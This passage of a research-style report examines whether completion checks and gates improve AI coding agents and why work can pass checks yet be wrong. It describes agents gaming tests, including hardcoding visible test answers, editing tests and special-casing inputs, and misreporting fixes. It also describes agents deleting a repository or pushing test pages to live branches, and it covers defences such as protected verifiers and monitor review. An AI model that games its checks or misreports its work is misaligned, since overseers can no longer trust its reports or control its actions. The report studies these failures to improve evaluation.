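assert underlying_flush.called
```

One model changed `write()` to flush the stream every time but did not fix `flush()`. The test still passed because the two calls to `write()` had already triggered the event that the last line checks for. The model reported a fix, and the result met Gao's own rule for a supported completion. When Gao cleared the record of earlier events just before calling `flush()`, the repair failed. The change also broke programs that passed Django an output object without a `flush()` method, which now crashed when they wrote to it.

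Another model repaired the same bug properly. The original test failed before each repair and passed after it, so no rule based only on those results could tell the two repairs apart. An evaluator would have to find out which operation caused the event that the test detected.

A check can also pass for one operation while a related one stays broken. In another Django task, a model repaired the component that restarts a development server when a source file changes. The repair removed duplicate entries from the list of watched files, as the selected tests required. Those tests confirmed that the list was correct, but not that the server would restart. When Gao simulated a file system with coarse timestamps, the repaired component missed both file changes, while the official fix detected them. The timing was artificial, and Gao doesn't claim that the failure is common.

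Sometimes the check never tests the work. One model edited a Django function that the test program uses during startup, and its edit used a name that the file didn't import. Both test suites crashed during startup, but the model still reported that it had fixed the bug. Gao records such a result as unknown rather than as a failed repair, because the selected tests never ran. A gate that required exit code 0 would have stopped this session from ending, but an evaluator who counted the crash as a failed test would misreport the result. When Gao temporarily substituted the original function during startup, the tests ran and the repair failed them.

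A verdict also applies only to a particular version. Gao counts a repair as supported only if the latest pass on each required check is for the final source code. Jarmak would also record the version of the verifier and the identity of the environment, and give each corrected version of the work a new identity so that an earlier verdict isn't applied to it. The invoicing business needs the same information because, if someone corrects the March invoice list after the session, the old pass still refers to the old list.

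A pass doesn't confirm the agent's explanation of a repair, even when the repair is right. In a task on a C++ library, two of Gao's procedures produced working repairs that passed in all 32 test situations, but the accompanying notes gave the wrong cause. A developer who relied on those notes to look for similar bugs would start in the wrong place.

Gao chose tasks where these problems were likely to appear and designed many of the additional tests after seeing the repairs, so the cases illustrate how a pass can mislead but can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Several other faulty repairs failed tests that the projects already had, so running the whole existing suite would have been enough to expose them.

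An evaluator can avoid some of these mistakes by recording a pass as a statement about what ran. For the completeness check, the record might read, "At commit 4f2a, the export for March 2026 contained every invoice number on the list of 2 April, and no others." A summary such as "the export works" would also cover the customers' names, the other eleven months and every later version of the program, none of which the check examined.

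## Do agents do better work when they must pass a check before stopping?

Agents probably do better work when they must pass a check before stopping, but most of the evidence comes from gates that prompt the agent to recheck its work, not from gates that run a command. Those gates raised success rates by zero to about six percentage points on average, and the effect varied a lot between models.

A required check could improve an agent's work because it keeps the agent working, or because a failed check gives it useful information, such as the numbers of the missing invoices. Timing may matter too, since an agent that learns of a mistake early can fix it before building on it. If the extra work alone explains the gain, a harness could skip the check and prompt every agent to continue. Otherwise, if the gain comes from the information, someone has to write a check that finds the mistake.

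### Seventeen designs and seven models

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods of checking an agent's work. It tested seven coding models from the Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax families on about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of command-line tasks, and about 30 from SWE-Bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times per method, and automatic tests graded the results. Without added verification, the agents solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-Bench ones.

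The designs fall into four layers, based on when the harness intervenes and what does the checking. The table gives the range of average changes within each layer, in percentage points. Costs are shown as multiples of what the same models cost without added verification.

| Layer | What happens | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | The prompt tells the agent to run its work before finishing | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
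| Reminders (3 designs) | The harness repeats this advice during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Completion gates (8 designs) | The harness sends the agent back once when it tries to stop | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for gates that reject the work |
| Independent review (4 designs) | A second model tests the work and reports defects | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

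These figures are noisy. A single trial changes a model's score by more than a point. If all trials were independent, chance would typically shift one model's result by about seven points and the average over seven models by about three. The actual variation from chance is probably smaller, because every design ran on the same tasks.

Nearly all the comparisons also share one set of baseline runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every design would look better than it is. This may have happened to some extent, because all 17 averages on Terminal-Bench are positive, even for a gate that only has the agent reread its changes. Comparisons between designs don't have this problem.

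### What the completion gates did

Like a stop hook, these gates act when the agent tries to stop. The harness then sends one fixed message and lets the agent stop on its next attempt, whatever it has done in between. The harness doesn't run a command to check the work, so the study is only indirect evidence about the gates this report describes.

| What the message tells the agent | How the harness sends it | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench |
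|---|---|---|---|
| Reread every change | Automated notice | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run the work and read the output | Automated notice | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Run the work and read the output | System message | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Double-check by running the work | User message | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| Double-check by running the work | User message, sometimes early | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| The task is not complete | Automated notice | +4.0 | +5.3 |
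| The task is not complete | User message | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| The task is not complete | User message, sometimes early | +6.0 | +6.2 |

In the last three rows, the harness sends every agent that tries to stop a message saying that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete. No such verification has taken place. The gate therefore rejects all work on the first attempt and accepts all work on the next, whether or not the work is correct.

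Even so, the blanket rejections raised SWE-Bench scores more than the requests to check did. The average gain was 5.2 points for the three rejecting gates and 1.1 for the other five. On Terminal-Bench, the average gains were 4.0 and 3.3 points. The SWE-Bench result is surprising because the agents solved most of those tasks without a gate, so much of the work the harness rejected was probably already correct.

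The agents did far more work after a rejection than after a request to reread their changes. On Terminal-Bench, the median agent took 12 to 19 further steps after a rejection sent as a user message, depending on the model, and 4 to 6 after a reread request. Agents changed files in 86% to 96% of the rejected sessions and in 38% to 66% of the reread-only sessions. The extra work explains why the rejecting gates raised costs by roughly half to three-quarters.

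The effect of the gates differs widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Terminal-Bench, the eight gates raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 3.6 to 15.5 points, while Kimi-K2.7-Code's results ranged from a loss of 7.1 to a gain of 1.2. MiniMax-M2.5 gained from all eight on SWE-Bench. The gate that sends its rejection as a user message raised GLM-5.2's score by 13.8 points on SWE-Bench but lowered it by 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. Some of this variation is chance, but the consistent gains for Qwen3.7-Max and MiniMax-M2.5 suggest that models do respond differently to the gates.

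The early versions of the gates also send their message once 80% of the time limit has passed, if the agent hasn't tried to stop by then. This raised the average gain for both messages on both benchmarks, perhaps partly because an agent that works until time runs out never reaches an ordinary gate. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, reached the ordinary rejecting gate in only 57% of its Terminal-Bench runs. Its gain rose from 3.6 points to 17.9 with the early version.

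A rejection can lead an agent to find its mistake even when it gives no details. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. After an early rejection, it rechecked the pattern and noticed that the pattern missed any date that came before the address. It fixed this and passed. In the baseline run, the same model kept the mistake and failed.

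### Review by a second model

In the independent-review designs, when the agent finishes, the harness starts a second model, the critic, with an empty context and gives it the task and the agent's changes. The critic can run commands in the agent's live environment. Its instructions are to test the work by running it and never to modify it. If the critic approves, the session ends. If it objects, the harness sends its findings to the agent and accepts the next version without another review.

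Zhang and colleagues tested four review designs, varying whether the critic also saw a record of the agent's session and whether it drew its checks from the task alone or also from the agent's claims. None of the four was best on both benchmarks. On average, they raised scores by 7.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 5.4 on SWE-Bench, roughly twice the average gains from the eight gates. The best review design beat the best gate by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench but only 0.4 on SWE-Bench.

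The difference in cost between rejecting gates and reviews is clearer. Per 100 Terminal-Bench attempts, the best rejecting gate solved six more tasks but added the cost of 60 to 76 ordinary attempts, or at least ten for each extra success. The best review design added the cost of fewer than three ordinary attempts per extra success. Review costs less partly because the session ends at once when the critic approves good work, whereas a blanket rejection restarts every session it reaches. The critic also ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which is priced at about a fifth of Qwen3.7-Max.

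The critic's findings could be precise. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max translated an accounting program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The new version matched the old one on every transaction the agent tried. The critic tried a payment larger than the account balance and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL format has no room for one. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the external tests. Without the review, the same model compared the two programs on its own examples and declared success, but failed the external tests.

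An exit-code gate can block an agent from stopping more than once, but most of the gain beyond the first round of review came from the second. With one round, the seven models solved 62.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at $0.47 per attempt. Up to two rounds gave 65.6% at $0.61, and up to four gave 66.1% at $0.77. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

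Review had its clearest advantage on work that people judge by looking at it. Human raters compared games, drawings and small applications made with and without added verification, without knowing which was which. Work made with the one gate in this test won 2.7 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. For the review designs, the margin was between 13.2 and 23.8 points.

### Effort, information or timing?

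The blanket rejections give a rough measure of what extra effort achieves alone, since their message contains nothing about the work. On SWE-Bench, blanket rejection gained 5.2 points and independent review gained 5.4. Effort could therefore account for most of the improvement, although an agent may also search differently when it believes a test has failed. On Terminal-Bench, blanket rejection gained 4.0 points and review gained 7.7, so the critic's findings apparently helped. The comparison isn't clean, because review also brings in another model and restarts fewer sessions.

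Timing seems to matter less for accuracy. One reminder design and one gate send almost the same system message, but the reminder sends it after edits and the gate sends it when the agent tries to stop. The reminder raised accuracy by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on SWE-Bench, while the gate raised it by 4.5 and 1.5. There was room for earlier checking, since agents in baseline runs on Terminal-Bench followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns, depending on the model, with a recognisable check before they edited again. The three reminder designs also cut the average amount of text that agents generated on Terminal-Bench by 14% to 25%.

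Zhang and colleagues advise against asking an agent to recheck its own work at completion, because the gains are small for the resources used. This advice doesn't apply to an exit-code gate, which blocks only work that fails and uses no model tokens when the work passes. The gate should therefore waste much less effort than sending all work back for a recheck.

However, a blanket rejection or a critic can help with defects that a fixed command misses. If a check on the log pattern had no line with a date before the address, the faulty pattern would have passed. The blanket rejection at least sent the agent back to look. A critic can devise a test for the particular program it is reviewing.

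To test this directly, researchers could give the same model the same tasks under four conditions: no check before stopping, a rejection regardless of the work's quality, a check command that reports only that it failed, and a check command that also returns its output. They would grade the results with held-out tests. Comparing the second and third conditions would show how much it helps to reject only failed work, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much the command's output helps.

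### An FFmpeg build that wasn't finished

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to an acceptance check. A model studied an agent's sessions and rewrote parts of the harness to prevent the failures it found. In one task, the agent had to build FFmpeg 0.10.16, a program for converting video. The instructions required `ldd`, which lists the shared libraries a program loads, to show `libavcodec`, `libavformat` and `libx264`.

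The agent built a working program, ran `ldd` and searched the output for the three names. Only `libx264` appeared, because the agent had built the other two as static libraries, which become part of the program file. The agent declared the task complete without running another command. Its harness requires two declarations in a row, so the agent declared it complete again and the session ended. Nine of the ten external tests passed.

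The rewritten harness extracts the acceptance checklist from the task. If the agent declares completion without running anything, the harness shows the checklist again with an instruction to run the checks. In a later session, the agent responded by writing and running a script that included the `ldd` checks. The output eventually listed all three libraries, and all ten tests passed. All three sessions in that round succeeded, after all three in the first round had failed. The harness had changed in other ways by then, and Wu and colleagues say their cases don't isolate the effect of any single change.

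In the first session, the agent already had the evidence that its build was wrong, so asking it to confirm added nothing. A short command would have enforced the requirement:

```bash
libs=$(ldd /usr/local/bin/ffmpeg)
for lib in libavcodec libavformat libx264; do
  grep -q "$lib" <<< "$libs" || exit 1
done
```

The agent's own command would not have worked as a gate. It searched for all three names with one `grep` pattern, so it would exit with code 0 even if it found only `libx264`.

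Wu and colleagues also tested rewriting only the part of the harness that decides whether the task is complete. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each, the success rate of a DeepSeek model rose from 47.6% to 49.4%. That is five more successes in 267 attempts, too few to rule out chance. The average session length fell from 34.7 steps to 31.1. Rewriting all five parts of the harness raised the success rate to 52.4%.

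### Gates inside larger harnesses

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from a harness that combines runtime checks with a stop hook. The harness divides a session into phases such as planning, execution and review. The agent must issue a command to leave a phase, and the harness blocks the move if the phase's conditions aren't met. The stop hook, which works with Codex and Claude Code, sends the agent back to work unless it has reached a final phase or is blocked by something outside its control.

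With this harness, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.1% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a published score of 83.1% for the same model in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.3%, compared with 84.9%. The 95.3% figure comes from a public submission that was still under review in August 2026. Qin and colleagues accept that four of its successes shouldn't count, which lowers the score to 94.4%. Excluding all nine successes that reviewers flagged as possible attempts to exploit the grading would lower it to 93.3%.

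These gains don't measure the effect of the gate alone, because Qin and colleagues developed the phases, instructions and checks together by studying failures on the same benchmark. They didn't test the parts separately. The reference scores come from earlier public runs, so other differences in the setup may also contribute. Some of the improvement may not come from better work. In tasks about inserting DNA, the benchmark's grader requires a convention that isn't in the instructions, and Qin and colleagues say that repeated feedback from the grader can lead the harness to reproduce it.

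StateM's harness can run commands and test conditions itself, but it also accepts checklists that the agent fills in, so not every check is independent of the agent. In Qin and colleagues' example configuration, "Tests or verification were run" is a checklist item, and the harness itself tests only that a progress file exists and isn't empty.

One task shows how a check before completion could help. The agent had to set up a web server that publishes whatever a user pushes to it through Git. GPT-5.5 could configure every component, but it failed all five attempts in Codex. It passed all five in StateM, where it couldn't finish until it had cloned the repository, made a change, pushed it and fetched the resulting page. The comparison is between whole harnesses, so other differences could have contributed, but the required check closely matches the reported failure.

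The gains were much smaller on BusinessBench, a set of office and web tasks. Qin and colleagues used past failures to develop separate checks for six families of tasks, then froze the checks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. Success rose from 84.4% to 85.8% across the set-aside tasks, and from 86.1% to 91.7% on the tasks used for development. The checks evidently worked best on the tasks they were developed from.

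*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of completion checks. Its automatic procedure added four mechanisms to a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all concerned with the evidence for completion, and left the model and the rest of the harness unchanged. The success rate on 100 difficult terminal tasks, with four attempts each, rose from 56.75% to 64%.

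The share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts rose from 37% to 51%, while the share it solved at least once rose only from 71% to 73%. This suggests that the mechanisms mainly prevented lapses on tasks the model could already do, as a gate that catches occasional mistakes would. The mechanisms were chosen using the same 100 tasks, so the gain on them may be somewhat overstated. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used to choose the mechanisms, the final harness raised the success rate by 3.1 points.

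### When more checking made the work worse

Running a test can damage the work it tests. Zhang and colleagues describe two such failures on another task about publishing web pages through Git. Kimi-K2.7-Code, when told to recheck its work, sent test pages to the live branches and left them there. Qwen3.7-Max, which was told at the start to run the finished work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the pages, and the model tried to rebuild everything but failed. Both models had passed without the added instructions. A gate that runs commands carries the same risk unless it works on a copy or restores the original state afterwards.

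A check may also find a defect too late for the agent to fix it. In a task about cancelling parallel jobs, a critic correctly reported that GLM-5.2's program didn't finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it had repaired the program. If a gate runs only at the end, some of the time budget must be left for repairs.

Adding more checks can also make results worse. Wang and colleagues' version with all four mechanisms did best on the difficult tasks used for development, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for the version with three. They also developed a harness for GPT-6-sol, and each model did worse with the other's harness than with its own. The GPT-6-sol harness concentrated on recovering sessions and showing the agent what had changed, so a completion check that helps one model may not address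 another's usual mistakes.

StateM's configuration for GPT models also didn't help DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose score went from 82.7% to 82.0%. The drop is about three attempts out of 445, too few to show clear harm. After Qin and colleagues spent $37 adapting the configuration to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score rose to 88.1%.

Two BusinessBench families also got worse in the first evaluation. RefactorBench, which involves restructuring code, fell by 2.8 points, and the shop-inventory tasks fell by 3.7. Each task was run only once per condition, so these drops probably represent only a few tasks. Qin and colleagues attribute them to checks on the wrong things. The code checks emphasized small changes and backward compatibility, although the tasks required the agent to replace every old reference. The inventory checks required a lot of general procedure but didn't cover the rules that connected the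 shop's systems, such as which items to update in each one and when to send an email that couldn't be unsent. After they replaced the general procedure with checks on those rules, a new run scored 90.1%, compared with 86.4% without StateM. They had already seen the evaluation results, so the new score isn't an independent test.

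## Why can work pass every check and still be wrong?

Checks cover only part of a requirement, so work can pass all of them and still have a defect in the part they leave out. This incompleteness affects programs written by people as much as those written by agents. An agent that keeps working until the checks pass creates a further problem, because it may produce something that satisfies the checks but not the requirement.

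Adding checks reduces the gaps in what they cover. It does less to stop an agent from fitting its work to the checks, because an agent that can see the new checks can fit its work to those too.

### Defects outside the checks

Suppose the invoice export passes all four commands and the business sends the file to its tax adviser. The program writes dates with the month first, so an invoice from 4 March appears as 03/04/2026, and the adviser's software reads it as 3 April. None of the commands checks the date column. In April the business issues its first credit note, and the export prints the amount without the minus sign. The totals check didn't catch this because it ran on March data, which had no credit notes.

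A simple formula shows how much the number of tests matters. If a defect affects a fraction *f* of all cases, and someone picks *n* cases at random to test, the probability that every test misses the defect is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

In the earlier example, a web layout program gave floats the wrong size. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark had 2 public tests on floats and 22 hidden ones. They provide the public tests only so that the agent can confirm its reading of the instruction. If an error affected a quarter of all float layouts, 2 random tests would both miss it 56% of the time, and 22 would all miss it 0.2% of the time. But people rarely choose tests at random. They tend to test ordinary cases, so extra tests of the same kind usually help less than random ones would.

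A defect can also be in something the agent had no reason to touch. In one task from the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had to move an old Java application to newer software without changing its behaviour. The model also upgraded Guice, a library that connects a program's components, without being asked. The upgrade changed how the application routed two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reverted the change. A check written only for the requested changes would have passed both versions.

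### Patches that stop the crash but don't fix the bug

Security bugs make incompleteness easy to measure because they often come with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. An obvious acceptance check runs the patched program on that input and fails the patch if the program still crashes.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured how much this check misses. It used 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, each with the tests that the project's developers added along with the real fix. An agent received a description of the bug and wrote a patch. The harness then built the program and ran the proof of concept ten times, followed by the project's existing tests and finally the developers' new tests.

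One example is PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated both arguments as text when neither was. PHP's developers corrected the condition that determines how PHP treats the arguments. A defensive patch instead raises an error just before the crash if either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. Only the developers' new test detects this.

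The results for three generations of models, as percentages:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 32.7 |

If a team had accepted every Opus 4.7 patch that stopped the crash, about a third of those patches would have failed the developers' tests. The existing tests would have helped little, since the developers wrote them before fixing the bug. Some of the failures may be excusable, because a developer's test can require a convention that the bug report doesn't mention. But the defensive PHP patch is wrong, because it breaks a call that PHP is meant to support.

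In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate rose by 16.9 percentage points on the developers' tests and by 12.5 on the crash check. They write that the developers' tests improved more slowly, which fits better if they mean the remaining failures. Between the oldest and newest model, the share of bugs that still crashed fell by more than half, while the share that failed the developers' tests fell by less than a third.

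*PatchBench* (2026) found a similar gap with newer models. Across 11 agents and 213 tasks, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks once the patches also had to pass further security and behaviour tests. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped more than 97% of the crashes and solved 59.2% of the tasks.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

Developers' tests can also miss problems. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared an automated score with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers from three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

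The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only about 68% of these. Maintainers evidently disagree with earlier merge decisions fairly often, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is wrong. They rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of the disagreements were about finishing touches.

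METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

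The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 human patches. Chance could easily move that figure by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Whether the second kind of patch is wrong depends on what the user needs. A team that wants readable code has a requirement that the automated tests don't cover, while someone who needs the program to work once may not care.

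Other features of the study could have widened or narrowed the gap. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated tests, but they knew that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

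The choice of judge also changed the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when the automated tests judged the work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

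### When the agent works towards the checks

A completion gate accepts the first version that passes its checks. Suppose an agent has written a general tax calculation, but it gets two March invoices wrong and the agent can't find the cause. It could keep looking, or it could add an exception for those two invoices. With the exception, the work passes the totals check immediately, but the calculation is still faulty, so the next month's export is wrong too.

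*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible test results can depart from the quality of the work. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. The held-out tests, which the agent cannot see, average 93 per task.

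The visible tests cover features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. On the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine the features, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

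Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but the held-out results varied far more. Claude Code's held-out score was 43 to 48 points below its visible score across all the methods compared for organising the search for a solution. Weaker models had larger gaps on average, although their visible scores were similar.

The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The parts of a larger program can interact in many more ways, and the number of visible tests doesn't grow as fast. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

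In the most extreme case described in detail, Codex had to write a C compiler. It produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and looked them up instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent kept the lookup program over the real compiler because it compared them by their visible scores.

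Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, which usually means raising a score without doing the intended task. That seems too broad, because an agent that had read only the specification might also have failed to connect grouping with joins. The cause would then be incompetence, which the incomplete visible tests didn't catch. Zhao and colleagues argue that a correct program would pass both sets of tests, which shows that the work is wrong but not that the agent was aiming at the visible tests. To distinguish reward hacking from incompetence, someone would have to give the same agent the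 same specification without visible tests and compare the held-out scores.

The results on longer searches are more direct evidence. The typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. If unfinished work were the only cause, more search should have closed the gap. The extra steps improved some programs, but they also gave the search more chances to find one that scored well without working.

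In a more controlled comparison, Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs with and without the proof of concept that would later test its patch. With it, the agent stopped the crash in 95% of cases instead of 69%, a gain of 16 bugs, and passed the developers' tests in 48% instead of 42%, a gain of 4. Seeing the proof of concept helped the agent pass that check much more than it helped the agent repair the bug. The four extra repairs are too few to rule out chance, since the study ran each condition once per bug. In C and C++, where the proof of concept was usually a binary file that the agent couldn't easily interpret, giving it to the agent made no difference to either result.

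### Tests that contradict the specification

It's often hard to tell whether an agent that passed a faulty check was careless or exploited it deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made this easier by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that correct work can't pass. In the one-off version, a test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the conflicting version, two tests expect different results from the same input, so no consistent program can pass both.

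The instructions told agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has broken these instructions, so the ideal score is 0%. Zhong and colleagues tried the original human fix and an empty patch on each altered SWE-bench task, and removed any task that either one passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested case or interfered with the comparison.

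The lower figure, for the conflicting tasks, is stronger evidence of exploitation than the higher one. A single wrong value in a large test file can look like a requirement missing from the issue, so an agent may follow it in good faith, but it can't pass two contradictory tests in good faith.

These models date from 2025, and the rates depend heavily on the instructions. More recent evidence indicates that the behaviour hasn't disappeared, though this evidence comes from tasks that have a legitimate solution. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

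### Three time horizons for one model

Exploits can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks. METR counted as cheating any attempt to raise the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

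The estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. METR considers none of them robust.

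Each way of scoring an attempt in which the agent cheated has a flaw. The agent passed the check, but we don't know whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats. Because of these problems, METR relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

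A team that judges an agent by how often it passes its completion gate could overestimate the agent in the same way, because an undetected exploit counts as a pass.

### Instructions and a way to stop

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what to do when the tests look wrong. Zhong and colleagues compared prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. GPT-5 exploited the tests in 92% of cases under the loosest prompt, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and in 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The effect was much smaller on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

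Giving agents a formal way to stop worked better there. When an agent could submit a flag that asked for human help and ended the session, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Success on ordinary tasks fell slightly, presumably because some agents asked for help when they didn't need it.

By contrast, allowing more attempts with feedback raised the average exploit rate across all models from 33% to 38% on conflicting tasks, while the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%. A gate that sends failed work back therefore needs some protection against exploits, even if it mostly leads to honest corrections.

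### Protecting the check files

Making tests read-only stops an agent from passing by editing them, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing code that recognises a tested case. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, exploits fell substantially for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly relied on editing tests. The change helped less with OpenAI's models because they used a wider range of methods. The agents' success on ordinary tasks stayed close to what it was with full access.

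The protection has to cover the expected results and the recorded verdict as well as the test code. Le and colleagues describe an early version of their harness that accidentally gave the agent access to the folder containing the real fix, because it stored the agent's files and the evaluator's files together. In one run, the agent examined that folder in its first six tool calls and then wrote a patch identical to the developers' own.

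Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own verifiers before using them. Some early versions accepted submissions that altered the recorded result. In one, stored outputs could make an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They added a new check after each successful attack. The final verifiers run in a separate container, rebuild the program from source, and run it under a user account that can't read the expected results or write the verdict. The invoicing business could do the same on a smaller scale by running the export under an account that can't open `/srv/checks`.

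### Review by someone else

A reviewer can notice that code makes an exception for two invoices, even if the code passes every test. METR's maintainers found many problems that the automated tests had missed. But human review is slow. It's also inconsistent, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. As agents write more code, people will be able to read a smaller share of it.

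Models can also review an agent's session for exploits, with mixed success. Zhong and colleagues had models examine sessions in which an agent had passed a test that could be passed only by cheating. The models detected 86% to 89% of the exploits on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files and longer sessions. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark, *EvilGenie*, on which model judges detected exploits better than held-out tests did. Detecting exploits is a narrower job than deciding whether code is correct, which models have done badly, as the results from Cuadron and Gupta showed earlier.

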